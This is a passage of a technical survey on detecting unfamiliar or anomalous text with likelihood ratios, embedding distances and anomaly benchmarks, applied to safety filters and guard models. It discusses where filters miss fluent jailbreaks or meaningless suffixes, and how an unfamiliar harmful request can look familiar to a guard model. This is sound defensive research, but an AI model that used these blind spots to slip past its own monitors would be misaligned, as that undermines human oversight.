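All these filters rely on a model giving lower probabilities to text unlike its reference set. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that the opposite can happen with images. Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, was trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, but it gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on.

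They reported results in bits per dimension, the average negative base-2 log likelihood per pixel value. This is the image counterpart of the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles, from the same source as the training images, scored 3.464, while the house numbers scored 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. On average, then, the model gave a house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a photograph.

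Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap for a simplified version of Glow by the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model. They cautioned against using likelihood to recognise inputs similar to the training data until researchers understand this behaviour better.

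A sequence can be more probable than any other and still be atypical. If a weighted coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But so many sequences have roughly ten tails that one of them nearly always comes up, while 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would miss the 100 heads.

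The reversal also occurs in text. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used newsgroup posts as the reference set and short sentences from film reviews as the OOD texts. They scored each text by its likelihood under Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and treated low likelihood as suspect. The AUROC was 0.008, so nearly every review sentence had a higher likelihood than nearly every newsgroup post.

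Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since the posts were much longer. For example, a review sentence of 20 tokens at 5 nats each totals 100 nats, while a post of 300 tokens at 3 nats each totals 900. The sentence has the higher likelihood even though each of its tokens is harder to predict. Perplexity removes this bias by dividing by the number of tokens, but it doesn't remove every cause of the reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues compared images with equal numbers of pixel values, so length can't have caused their result.

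### Comparing two language models

A detector can correct for text that is predictable anywhere by comparing two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues developed this idea in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) while trying to recognise DNA from bacteria missing from a model's training data. Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which different bacteria can share.

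They treat each input as a mixture of background, which follows such broad statistics, and semantic content, which is specific to the reference set. In text, the background would include common words such as "the" and "of". If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is the product p × p(semantic). Ren and colleagues train one model, p, on the reference set and a second, p₀, to capture only the background. Their score is the log-likelihood ratio

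LLR(x) = log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and leaves log p(semantic) − log p₀(semantic). A low value suggests that the input is OOD. Ren and colleagues trained the background model on the same data after replacing letters at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. This destroys specific patterns but preserves the broad statistics. They tuned the replacement rate on a separate set of OOD examples or on simulated ones.

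For text, Zhang and colleagues found a ready-made pair of models. Developers often take a general model, the base, and fine-tune it on text from one field. The fine-tuned model can play the part of p and the base model the part of p₀. Their score turns the ratio upside down, so high values are suspect:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

If a model is fine-tuned on a cookery assistant's conversations, the words "Please can you tell me" have similar probabilities under the fine-tuned and base models, so they hardly affect the score. "Cumin" might have a probability of 2% under the fine-tuned model and 0.1% under the base model, which would lower the logarithm of the score by 3 nats. "Gearbox" might have probabilities of 0.01% and 0.2% respectively, which would raise it by 3 nats.

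The theoretical case for a ratio is strong. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector with the true distributions of familiar and unfamiliar texts would get the best possible recall at any false positive rate by thresholding the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two. In practice nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar texts, so the base model stands in for it. This assumes that unfamiliar inputs resemble human language in general, while using likelihood alone assumes that they are equally likely to be any string of tokens.

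On the newsgroup test, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000. The gain was smaller when the unfamiliar texts were closer to the reference set. On CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, the AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.917, while a method that also used the reference texts' category labels reached 0.982.

For a specialised service, the ratio could detect some readable jailbreaks that perplexity misses, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on jailbreaks. A fluent role-play script sent to the cookery assistant would probably be more likely under the base model than under the fine-tuned one, but so would a harmless question about a gearbox. On a general-purpose chatbot, where normal traffic covers almost every subject, the two models might differ too little for the ratio to help.

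Their spam experiments suggest that the ratio could also be worse than perplexity at detecting gibberish. They fine-tuned a model on legitimate text messages only and then tried to detect spam. Likelihood alone reached an AUROC of 0.960, and the ratio only 0.866. Zhang and colleagues note that spammers often misspell words on purpose to evade filters, so the messages don't resemble ordinary language. A misspelled word is improbable under both models, and dividing one probability by the other removes much of the signal. The same might happen with a meaningless suffix. Fine-tuning the second model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but the detector then depended on labelled examples of what it was supposed to catch.

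The ratio worked less well on short questions, which are common in chatbot traffic. With a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.21 on one set of general-knowledge questions and 0.13 on another, so it mostly ranked these questions as more familiar than the mathematics problems. When Zhang and colleagues had the model answer first and computed the ratio on the answer given the question, the AUROCs rose to 0.74 and 0.75. With a model fine-tuned for law, however, the same method had AUROCs of only 0.39 and 0.13. Only the ratio for the answer by itself stayed above 0.5 in every test, and a filter that uses it can't screen a prompt until the model has responded.

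## Can distance between text representations reveal an unfamiliar input?

Perplexity depends on how predictable a text's wording is, so it can miss fluent text about a topic the reference set doesn't cover. A distance-based detector instead turns each text into an embedding and measures its distance from the embeddings of the reference texts. These detectors easily separate very different kinds of text but do much worse on closely related kinds. Their scores also depend heavily on which model produces the embeddings.

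### From a prompt to a vector

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors pass through layers, 12 in a small model and often several dozen in a large one. Each layer adjusts a token's vector to reflect other tokens, so "bank" can have a different vector in a sentence about loans than in one about rivers. A 50-token prompt therefore has 50 vectors at every layer, which the detector has to reduce to one.

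The simplest way to represent a text as a single vector is to average the vectors of its tokens. Another is to keep only the last token's vector. This makes sense for most chatbots because their models let each token draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt. BERT and RoBERTa, small text models from 2018 and 2019, let each token draw on the tokens before and after it, so the vector of a special marker added at the start can represent the whole text.

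Averaging a text's token vectors can erase what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-dimensional vectors. Every reference text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that receives only the average can't tell them apart.

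The proposed remedy is a weighted average. The detector learns a vector from the reference texts and gives more weight to tokens that point in a similar direction. If the learned vector is near (1, 1), the average for a reference text moves towards its (1, 1) token. The two tokens of an unfamiliar text match the learned vector equally badly, so they get equal weight and their average stays near (0, 0). The full method learns many such vectors.

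Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model that summarises BBC news articles. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, a detector using plain averages missed 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while their detector missed 13%. The plain-average detector missed only 0.2% of chat dialogues, which are very different from news.

### From a reference set to a region

Once every reference text is a vector, the detector can summarise the whole set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector *z* is

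d(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks differences in directions where the reference texts vary a lot and enlarges them where the texts vary little. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5.

| Vector | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
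| (3, 0) | 3 | √(3² / 4) = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | √(1.5² / 0.25) = 3 |

The vector (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 1.5) in ordinary distance but only half as far in Mahalanobis distance. With a Mahalanobis threshold of 2, the detector would accept (3, 0) and flag (0, 1.5). The accepted region is an ellipse four times as long as it is wide.

Real embeddings have far more coordinates. With 4,096 of them, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 reference texts. Developers therefore often use shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance with a simpler one. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses shrinkage in a jailbreak detector that monitors a model's internal vectors while the model generates its answer.

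Shrinkage can change which text looks stranger. In the example above, moving both variances halfway to their average of 2.125 makes them about 3.06 and 1.19. The distances become 1.71 for (3, 0) and 1.38 for (0, 1.5), which reverses their order and makes (3, 0) the stranger text.

If the reference texts have labels, developers usually compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then measure an input's distance to the nearest mean. This method is still a common starting point. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, adds a term for how much an input's distances to the different classes vary.

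*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the class-by-class version to a guard model. It averages each prompt's token vectors in the second-to-last layer, computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags an input that is too far from both means. A prompt close to the unsafe mean counts as familiar, so the guard model has to block it. Feng and colleagues' detector could flag such a prompt itself because it is fitted only to safe conversations.

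### Neighbours, boundaries and energy

A single mean describes a reference set badly if the texts form separate clusters. For example, half of a cookery service's prompts might be about recipes and half about billing. On one coordinate, the two groups might centre on −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prompt at 0 would then have a Mahalanobis distance of zero from the overall mean, the lowest possible score, although no reference text is near it.

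A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector avoids this problem by comparing the new vector with individual reference texts:

d_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th closest reference vector. The prompt at 0 is now about four units from its nearest neighbours, while a typical recipe question is a small fraction of a unit from its own. A larger *k* makes the detector less sensitive to a single odd reference text. Some versions instead average the distances to the *k* nearest texts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) describes this option for screening questions to a system that answers from a fixed set of documents. Storing and searching the reference vectors takes more memory and computation than storing a mean and a matrix. A common variant uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between vectors and ignores their lengths.

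A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the reference vectors. The developer chooses roughly what share of them may fall outside, perhaps 5%, and the method fits the boundary as tightly as possible around the rest. A similarity function lets the boundary bend around separate clusters. If the function counts only very close vectors as similar, the boundary wraps around individual texts and excludes ordinary new ones. If it is too broad, the boundary takes in the empty space between clusters. Only the reference texts on or outside the boundary determine its position.

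Deep SVDD, a related method, trains a neural network to pull the reference texts towards a single centre, then scores new texts by their distance from it. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests with the news summariser, the best scoring method depended on which of the model's vectors were used. On the articles' vectors, Deep SVDD averaged an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.884 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.804 for kNN. On the vectors that the model produced while writing its summaries, kNN and Deep SVDD were almost level at 0.885 and 0.883, ahead of Mahalanobis distance at 0.860.

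The energy score isn't a distance, but it comes from the same vector. A classifier uses the vector to compute a logit for each label, which is a raw score that it then converts into a probability. If f_c(x) is the logit for label *c*, the energy is

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp( f_c(x) )

Energy is high when every logit is low, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a guard model gives one prompt logits of 6 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe", and gives another logits of 1 and −5. Both prompts get a 99.75% probability of being safe because the gap between their logits is the same. But their energies are about −6 and −1, so the second prompt looks less familiar. Energy depends only on the logits, so it can't reflect any feature of the text that doesn't affect them.

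### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning a model as a classifier teaches it to separate the labels, but can also make it lose other information. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured this effect on a 110-million-parameter version of RoBERTa in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023). Four of their eight tests used background shifts, where the OOD texts came from a different dataset for the same task, such as tweets instead of Wikipedia comments for toxicity detection. The other four used semantic shifts, where the OOD texts belonged to categories left out of training. The table gives average AUROC.

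| Score | Background shift, before fine-tuning | Background shift, after | Semantic shift, before | Semantic shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.933 | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.885 |
| kNN distance | 0.927 | 0.726 | 0.787 | 0.895 |
| Energy (needs a trained classifier) | – | 0.649 | – | 0.786 |

Fine-tuning improved detection of new categories but badly damaged detection of text from a new source. Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to the classifier discarding general features of language that don't help it choose a label. During fine-tuning on short film reviews, they repeatedly tested whether a second, simple classifier could still read two such features from the embedding: the sentence's length, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The simple classifier's accuracy fell along with the AUROC for detecting longer reviews from another site.

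Length was an easy clue in that test, since the short reviews averaged 19 tokens and the long ones 230. The high scores before fine-tuning may overstate how well the embeddings would detect a new source with texts of ordinary length. The drop after fine-tuning still matters for a safety filter, because a guard model is also a fine-tuned classifier and may learn to ignore the format or language of a prompt.

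Methods that keep the fine-tuned model close to the original recovered only part of the loss. Chen and colleagues had more success using both models. Their score, GNOME, computes a Mahalanobis distance in each model, subtracts that model's average distance for familiar texts, divides by the standard deviation of those distances, and averages the two results. If a text is one standard deviation above average in the original model and five in the fine-tuned one, its score is 3. Without the rescaling, the model with the larger distances would dominate the score. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, the share of OOD texts that GNOME missed was about 8 percentage points lower than for the best earlier method, averaged over the eight tests.

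### Reading more than one layer

Another way to recover lost information is to look at earlier layers. Detectors usually use the last layer or the one before it, but in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) found that the last layer was rarely the best. They fine-tuned six models of the BERT family as classifiers and tested them on more than 180 pairs of datasets in English, French, Spanish and German. The best layer changed with the OOD dataset, so a developer couldn't choose it without knowing what inputs the detector would face.

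One method scores a text at every layer, so a 12-layer model yields 12 scores. A second detector, which needs no out-of-distribution examples, compares the pattern of those scores with the patterns for the training texts. It can therefore flag a text whose scores are normal at the last layer but unusual in the middle layers.

Cosine similarity at the last layer alone gave an average AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR@95 of 22%. The best combination computed cosine similarity at each layer, then measured how central the resulting pattern was among the reference patterns. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR@95 of 2%, beating even a detector that always used the best single layer.

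Averaging the scores over layers can make detection worse. For Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.92 at the last layer but 0.74 for the plain average. This may be because the layers differ in scale, so one layer with very large distances could dominate the average. An isolation forest, a second-stage detector that measures how easily random splits separate a pattern from the rest, reached an AUROC of 0.94.

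Nearly all these tests measured how well a method could detect text from another dataset, often one built for a different task. This is usually easier than recognising a new kind of request within one service.

### The LLaMA models of 2023

Most of this research used small models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of large ones. It used four of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and represented each text by its last token's vector. Without fine-tuning, both Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity detected text from a different task with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size.

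They also ran a harder test on requests to a virtual assistant about banking or travel. Only half of the categories in each subject were familiar, so a request to transfer money might be familiar and a question about an account balance unfamiliar. The table shows results for Mahalanobis distance, with miss rates at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar requests.

| Model | Banking: AUROC | Banking: missed | Travel: AUROC | Travel: missed |
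|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.896 | 57% | 0.895 | 68% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.905 | 41% | 0.942 | 49% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.895 | 47% | 0.926 | 46% |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.951 | 26% | 0.959 | 18% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the familiar categories | 0.958 | 23% | 0.980 | 5% |

The largest model did best without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning the smallest one helped even more. Liu and colleagues mostly fine-tuned their models to write out the category name, which harmed detection less than attaching a separate classifier, as Chen and colleagues had done. But when short film reviews were the reference set, Liu and colleagues excluded the longer reviews because both datasets concern sentiment, so they didn't test the shift that fine-tuning had made so hard for RoBERTa to detect.

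Energy did poorly before fine-tuning, with AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.65 on text from other tasks, because an untuned model often doesn't answer with a category name. With a fine-tuned 7B model, cosine similarity needed only one reference example per category to score between 0.905 and 0.991. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5 with the same data because one example isn't enough to estimate how a category varies.

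Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine similarity to the spread of LLaMA's vectors. Two random requests had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 in LLaMA-7B and over 0.999 in a large RoBERTa model, whose vectors nearly all pointed the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same RoBERTa model, without fine-tuning, achieved a detection score of 0.998 with cosine similarity when newsgroup posts were the reference set.

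Smaller tests on two other models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA2-7B, gave broadly similar results. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how well a filter built on a current model would perform.

### Distant features and different sources

Li and colleagues argue that better models and scoring rules won't fix the underlying problem, because a text with unusual features may still have come from the reference source, and one with familiar features may not have. Their image classifier, for example, could barely distinguish dogs from the classes it was trained on.

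Even if the embedding contains the relevant difference, we may not know which directions the detector should use. Suppose OOD texts differ from the reference texts by three standard deviations in one direction and not at all in the others, with all directions independent and normally distributed. A detector that used only that one direction would have an AUROC of about 0.97. Mahalanobis distance over 1,000 directions would have an AUROC of about 0.56, because random variation in the other 999 would obscure the difference.

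Li and colleagues measured both problems with images. They tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, on three sets of unfamiliar images. For each pairing of classifier and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On the harder sets, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They treat its remaining errors as unavoidable for any detector using the same features. That is slightly too strong, since a classifier with a curved boundary might do better than a linear one.

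They then used the unfamiliar images to tune Mahalanobis distance. They found the main directions of variation in the combined data and kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the best result. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for two of the classifiers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on the other two, so a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be can't reliably choose which directions to keep.

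The covariance matrix hurt detection for a similar reason. As Li and colleagues blended it further towards a matrix that treats all directions alike, it described the familiar images less accurately, but detection steadily improved. Describing the reference set more accurately therefore does not guarantee better detection.

Extending the oracle result to text is an inference, because Li and colleagues' only test on text used logits instead of distances. The model in that test was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the logit-based detector missed about 95% of pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset. The caption pairs pose the same task with the same labels, so the model may have been confident because it was right. Accepting unfamiliar text that the model handles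 correctly is an error in OOD detection, but it may not harm a safety filter.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) provides closer evidence. Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts, leaving out those about Mac hardware. Detectors fitted only to familiar posts had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60 on the Mac posts, while a linear classifier given labelled examples of familiar and Mac posts reached 0.882. Unlike Li and colleagues' oracle, this classifier used changes in the embedding when Balachandran switched off parts of the model. Still, the model held information about the difference that detectors without labelled examples failed to use.

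Some apparent failures come from mistakes in the test. On a benchmark of business documents, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 at recognising memos as unfamiliar, but memos were in both the model's training data and the reference set. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.937.

### Replies to the objection

Many of Li and colleagues' examples involve a classifier trained on a fixed set of labels, but a filter can instead use a general-purpose text model, which has learned from far more varied material. The results for RoBERTa before fine-tuning and for LLaMA suggest that such a model's embeddings preserve many large differences between sources. The case for using one is weaker when the differences are small. Li and colleagues also tested a very large image model trained without labels on internet-scale data. On the hardest set, its oracle still fell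 more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and the best ordinary detector was well behind the oracle. Richer embeddings contain more of the differences that might matter, but also more directions that are irrelevant to any one of them.

A defender can also combine scores. Li and colleagues found that adding Mahalanobis distance to a classifier's confidence helped on one set of images but gave no consistent benefit on the others. Both scores came from the same model, so neither could supply information that the model had discarded. Combining scores is more likely to help in GNOME, because its two models preserve different information. But GNOME averages the two scores, which can weaken a strong signal. A text four standard deviations above average in one model and exactly average in the other scores only 2.

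Collecting examples of the differences that matter can also narrow the question. *TrajGuard*, for instance, uses known jailbreaks to choose which layers to read. But the main attraction of OOD detection is that it doesn't need such examples, and they may not cover later inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

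A filter arguably needs only to detect when the guard model's verdict is unreliable, regardless of where the prompt came from. Features far from the training data are a plausible warning that the verdict is unreliable. This approach fails when an unfamiliar prompt has familiar features. If a guard model represents a request to sabotage a medical device much as it represents ordinary technical support questions, it may label the request safe, and a distance detector using the same vectors will not flag it. A detector that uses embeddings from a different model could still catch the request.

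## What do general text anomaly benchmarks measure?

Few text collections come with labelled anomalies, so researchers usually build anomaly benchmarks from classification datasets. They pick one class, such as spam or world news, call it the anomaly, and fit detectors to the remaining texts. The resulting AUROC measures how well a detector separates that class from the rest. A detector that does this well may still miss text that is unusual in some other way.

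### From spam labels to an AUROC

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) has eight tests built this way. One starts from 5,574 text messages already labelled as spam or legitimate.

1. They stripped out web addresses, HTML tags and unnecessary special characters, then deleted any messages that had become duplicates.
2. They made spam the anomaly and discarded some of it, leaving 154 spam messages and 4,518 legitimate ones.
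3. They put 70% of the legitimate messages, about 3,160, in the training set. The other 1,355 or so and all the spam became the test set.
4. Each detector learned from the training messages, then scored every test message.
5. They compared the scores with the labels to compute AUROC, and averaged it over three runs.

Pairing every spam message in the test set with every legitimate message gives about 209,000 pairs. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.940, so it gave the spam message the higher score in about 196,000 of them.

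That detector, DATE, trains its own neural network instead of using a ready-made embedding. During training, a program replaces some of the words in normal messages, and the network learns to spot the replacements. DATE then scores a new message by the average probability the network assigns to its words having been replaced.

The cleaning in the first step may make the test less realistic for a safety filter, because web addresses and odd characters can be signs of spam or an attack. The split also raises the share of spam from 3.3% in the whole dataset to about 10% in the test set, because most of the legitimate messages go into training.

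The labels can also be questionable. One test built from news summaries treats the "World" category as anomalous and business news as normal, yet the two anomalies that Li and colleagues print as examples are about American and Indian share prices. A detector that classified those stories as normal would be scored as wrong, though many readers would classify them the same way.

### Four benchmarks

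Bejan and colleagues built the AD-NLP benchmark in 2023 partly because they considered one-off tests of this kind hard to reproduce and biased towards models that detect one sort of anomaly. The benchmark covers differences in topic and style, ungrammatical sentences and metaphors.

Testing each class in turn as the normal one exposed failures that a single test could have hidden. In one dataset, the classes are ten authors. After training on publications by the CIA, DATE separated them perfectly from the other nine authors' texts. Its AUROC was only 0.11 when it trained on Walter Scott, which means it usually scored other authors' writing as more normal than Scott's. DATE still had the highest average on five of the seven datasets. For the two simpler detectors, Bejan and colleagues searched for the settings that worked best against each set of outliers, which a developer can't do for attacks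 that don't exist yet.

More recent benchmarks concentrate on embeddings. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs eight embedding models with eight detectors on spam, fake news and offensive language. It keeps the original text intact, since any symbol might be a clue. It also leaves anomalies in the detectors' training data, which makes detection harder in one respect, because a spam message's nearest neighbours may be other spam messages. *TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) combines ten detectors with 33 embeddings and adds two methods designed for text.

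The table gives the best AUROC any method achieved on each benchmark's easiest and hardest datasets. When an AD-NLP dataset has more than one choice of normal class, its figure is the average over those choices.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Detectors | Embeddings | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-NLP | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.900 (news topics) | 0.572 (ungrammatical sentences) |
| NLP-ADBench | 8 | 11 | 2 | 0.973 (entertainment news) | 0.737 (negative film reviews) |
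| TAD-Bench | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.964 (spam emails) | 0.559 (offensive language) |
| Text-ADBench | 12 | 12 | 33 | 0.999 (Wikipedia entries) | 0.734 (negative film reviews) |

Negative film reviews are hard to detect because they share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary with the positive reviews that serve as normal data. A detector has to treat disapproval as the important difference, although nothing in its training data indicates this.

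### No method wins everywhere

NLP-ADBench tests eight general-purpose detectors on embeddings from both BERT and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and adds three methods that work directly on text, for a total of 19 combinations. LUNAR with the OpenAI embeddings was the strongest, leading on five of the eight datasets. LUNAR is a neural network that scores a text from its distances to its nearest neighbours. DATE did best on both spam datasets, and ECOD, which looks for extreme values in each coordinate of an embedding, did best on film reviews.

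On the text messages, LUNAR's AUROC was 0.719, compared with DATE's 0.940. Li and colleagues suggest that spam contains telltale words and numbers, which suit a method that examines individual tokens, while news topics differ mainly in meaning. They conclude that detectors using embeddings consistently beat methods trained directly on text, which is too strong. The two spam results count against it, and none of the eight detectors beat DATE on the news summaries when they used BERT embeddings, so the advantage depended on the OpenAI model.

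They also credit the OpenAI embeddings for having more coordinates than BERT's (3,072 against 768). But when they compressed the OpenAI embeddings to 768 coordinates, LUNAR's AUROC on the news summaries fell only from 0.907 to 0.890, still well above the 0.790 it reached with BERT. With another detector, the local outlier factor (LOF), compression removed most of the advantage. So the number of coordinates can matter, but it doesn't explain the whole gap.

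Some of the other published figures are doubtful. NLP-ADBench also reports AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall, which is high when a detector ranks anomalies ahead of nearly all normal texts. On negative Yelp reviews, ECOD with OpenAI embeddings has an AUROC of 0.598 and an AUPRC of 0.864. About one test review in six is an anomaly, and at that proportion a ranking with an AUROC of 0.598 can have an AUPRC of at most about 0.65, so the two figures can't both describe the same ranking.

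The same detector's score can also vary greatly between papers. On text messages from the same original collection, DATE had an AUROC of 0.940 in NLP-ADBench and 0.729 in Text-ADBench. Differences in text cleaning, training data or settings might explain the gap, but the share of spam in the test set can't, because AUROC doesn't depend on it. The gap is larger than many of the differences between rival detectors, so a small lead in one benchmark is weak evidence that a method is better.

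### Spam and offensive language

TAD-Bench is the most relevant of the four to content moderation. Many of its combinations exceeded 0.8 on spam, but the best scores were 0.642 for hate speech and 0.559 for offensive language.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the difference with two messages. One advertises painkillers with misspelled names and repeated letters, and its embedding lies at the edge of the collection. The other is a short post accusing a political movement of racism, and its embedding lies among those of normal posts. Cao and colleagues suggest that detecting offensive language often depends on tone, intent and the surrounding conversation, which the embeddings don't capture well. It is also possible that offensive posts aren't unusual on social media.

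The offensive-language dataset is too small for precise comparisons, with only 21 anomalies among 641 texts. The best AUROC on it is 0.559, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.13 by a standard approximation, so the best result could be no better than chance.

Larger embedding models weren't always better. On spam emails, the small open model MiniLM scored 0.963, compared with 0.964 for the best OpenAI result. Cao and colleagues found nearest-neighbour methods the most robust across tasks when they left the detectors at their default settings.

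### Simple detectors on strong embeddings

Text-ADBench's main finding is that deep detectors, which train a neural network on the embeddings, have no advantage over simpler ones when the embeddings come from large language models. The table gives AUROC averaged over the 12 datasets. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each embedding and tries to reconstruct it, and a large error suggests an anomaly. DPAD learns a more compact representation of the embeddings and then measures distances to nearest neighbours within it.

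| Detector | Type | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours (kNN) | Simple | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| One-class support vector machine | Simple | 0.747 | 0.897 |
| Autoencoder | Deep | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| LOF | Simple | 0.783 | 0.882 |
| DPAD | Deep | 0.751 | 0.873 |
| Deep SVDD | Deep | 0.701 | 0.850 |
| Isolation forest | Simple | 0.680 | 0.805 |

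Xiao and Fan rank the detectors by the last column, where kNN comes first. But a developer could only get those scores by knowing which of the 33 embeddings will work best on each dataset, which requires labelled anomalies. The autoencoder is slightly ahead when scores are averaged over all the embeddings. Both columns support the more modest claim that a simple detector can match a deep one, though isolation forest, which is also simple, does not.

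The choice of embedding had a large effect. kNN averaged 0.676 with GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, and 0.698 with BERT. Using the last token's vector usually worked better than averaging the vectors of all the tokens. But no embedding was best on every dataset. For the text messages, OpenAI's older ada-002 averaged 0.775 across the detectors, while its newer text-embedding-3-large averaged 0.654.

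Xiao and Fan found that, on each dataset, they could approximate each result by multiplying one number for the embedding by another for the detector. When they hid half of the results and predicted them from the rest, the average error was between 2.5% and 7.0%, depending on the dataset. A developer could use this method to avoid testing every combination of embedding and detector, but would still need labelled anomalies to test any of them.

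Xiao and Fan also gave two chat models 100 normal texts each and asked them to score ten new ones for abnormality. Mistral-7B averaged 0.559 over the 12 datasets, compared with 0.811 for an autoencoder using embeddings from a related model. But on single sentences from film reviews, Mistral-7B scored 0.821 and the autoencoder 0.556. Xiao and Fan attribute this to the chat model's ability to distinguish positive from negative sentiment. A guard model has a similar advantage when it has been trained on the relevant distinction. Both chat models were small and date from 2023 and 2024, so a current model might do better on the other datasets.

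### Combining several embeddings

If no embedding is always best, a detector could use several at once. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MCA². It trains a separate autoencoder for each embedding model and measures how badly each one reconstructs a text. It also trains the autoencoders to produce similar compressed versions of the same text, and treats a poor match as a further sign of an anomaly. Another small network sets each embedding's weight for each text.

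Liu and colleagues tested two sets of embeddings on ten datasets from NLP-ADBench and TAD-Bench. One set came from three OpenAI models, and the other from OpenAI, BERT, Qwen and Llama models. The table compares MCA², which uses embeddings from all three OpenAI models, with LUNAR, which uses embeddings from only the largest.

| Dataset | LUNAR, one embedding | MCA², three embeddings |
|---|---|---|
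| News summaries | 0.900 | 0.948 |
| Spam emails | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| Spam text messages | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Hate speech | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| Offensive language | 0.573 | 0.636 |
| COVID-19 misinformation | 0.965 | 0.953 |

One of the two versions of MCA² had the best score on nine of the ten datasets. DATE still scored highest on text messages, at 0.967. The offensive-language result improved but is still weak, and the improvement may be due to chance because the test set had the same 21 anomalies.

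Greater variety among the embeddings didn't generally help. The mixed set scored lower than the OpenAI set on nine datasets and higher only on COVID-19 misinformation. The most useful part of the method was matching the compressed versions. Without it, AUROC on film reviews fell from 0.838 to 0.659, while replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered AUROC there by only 0.0003. A developer might therefore do nearly as well with equal weights, though every prompt would still have to pass through several embedding models, which adds delay and cost.

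The comparison with LUNAR is also uncertain. On film reviews from NLP-ADBench, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.826 for LUNAR with the OpenAI embedding, while NLP-ADBench reports 0.647 for the same combination. MCA² improves on the higher score by only about 0.01.

### Another category or another dataset

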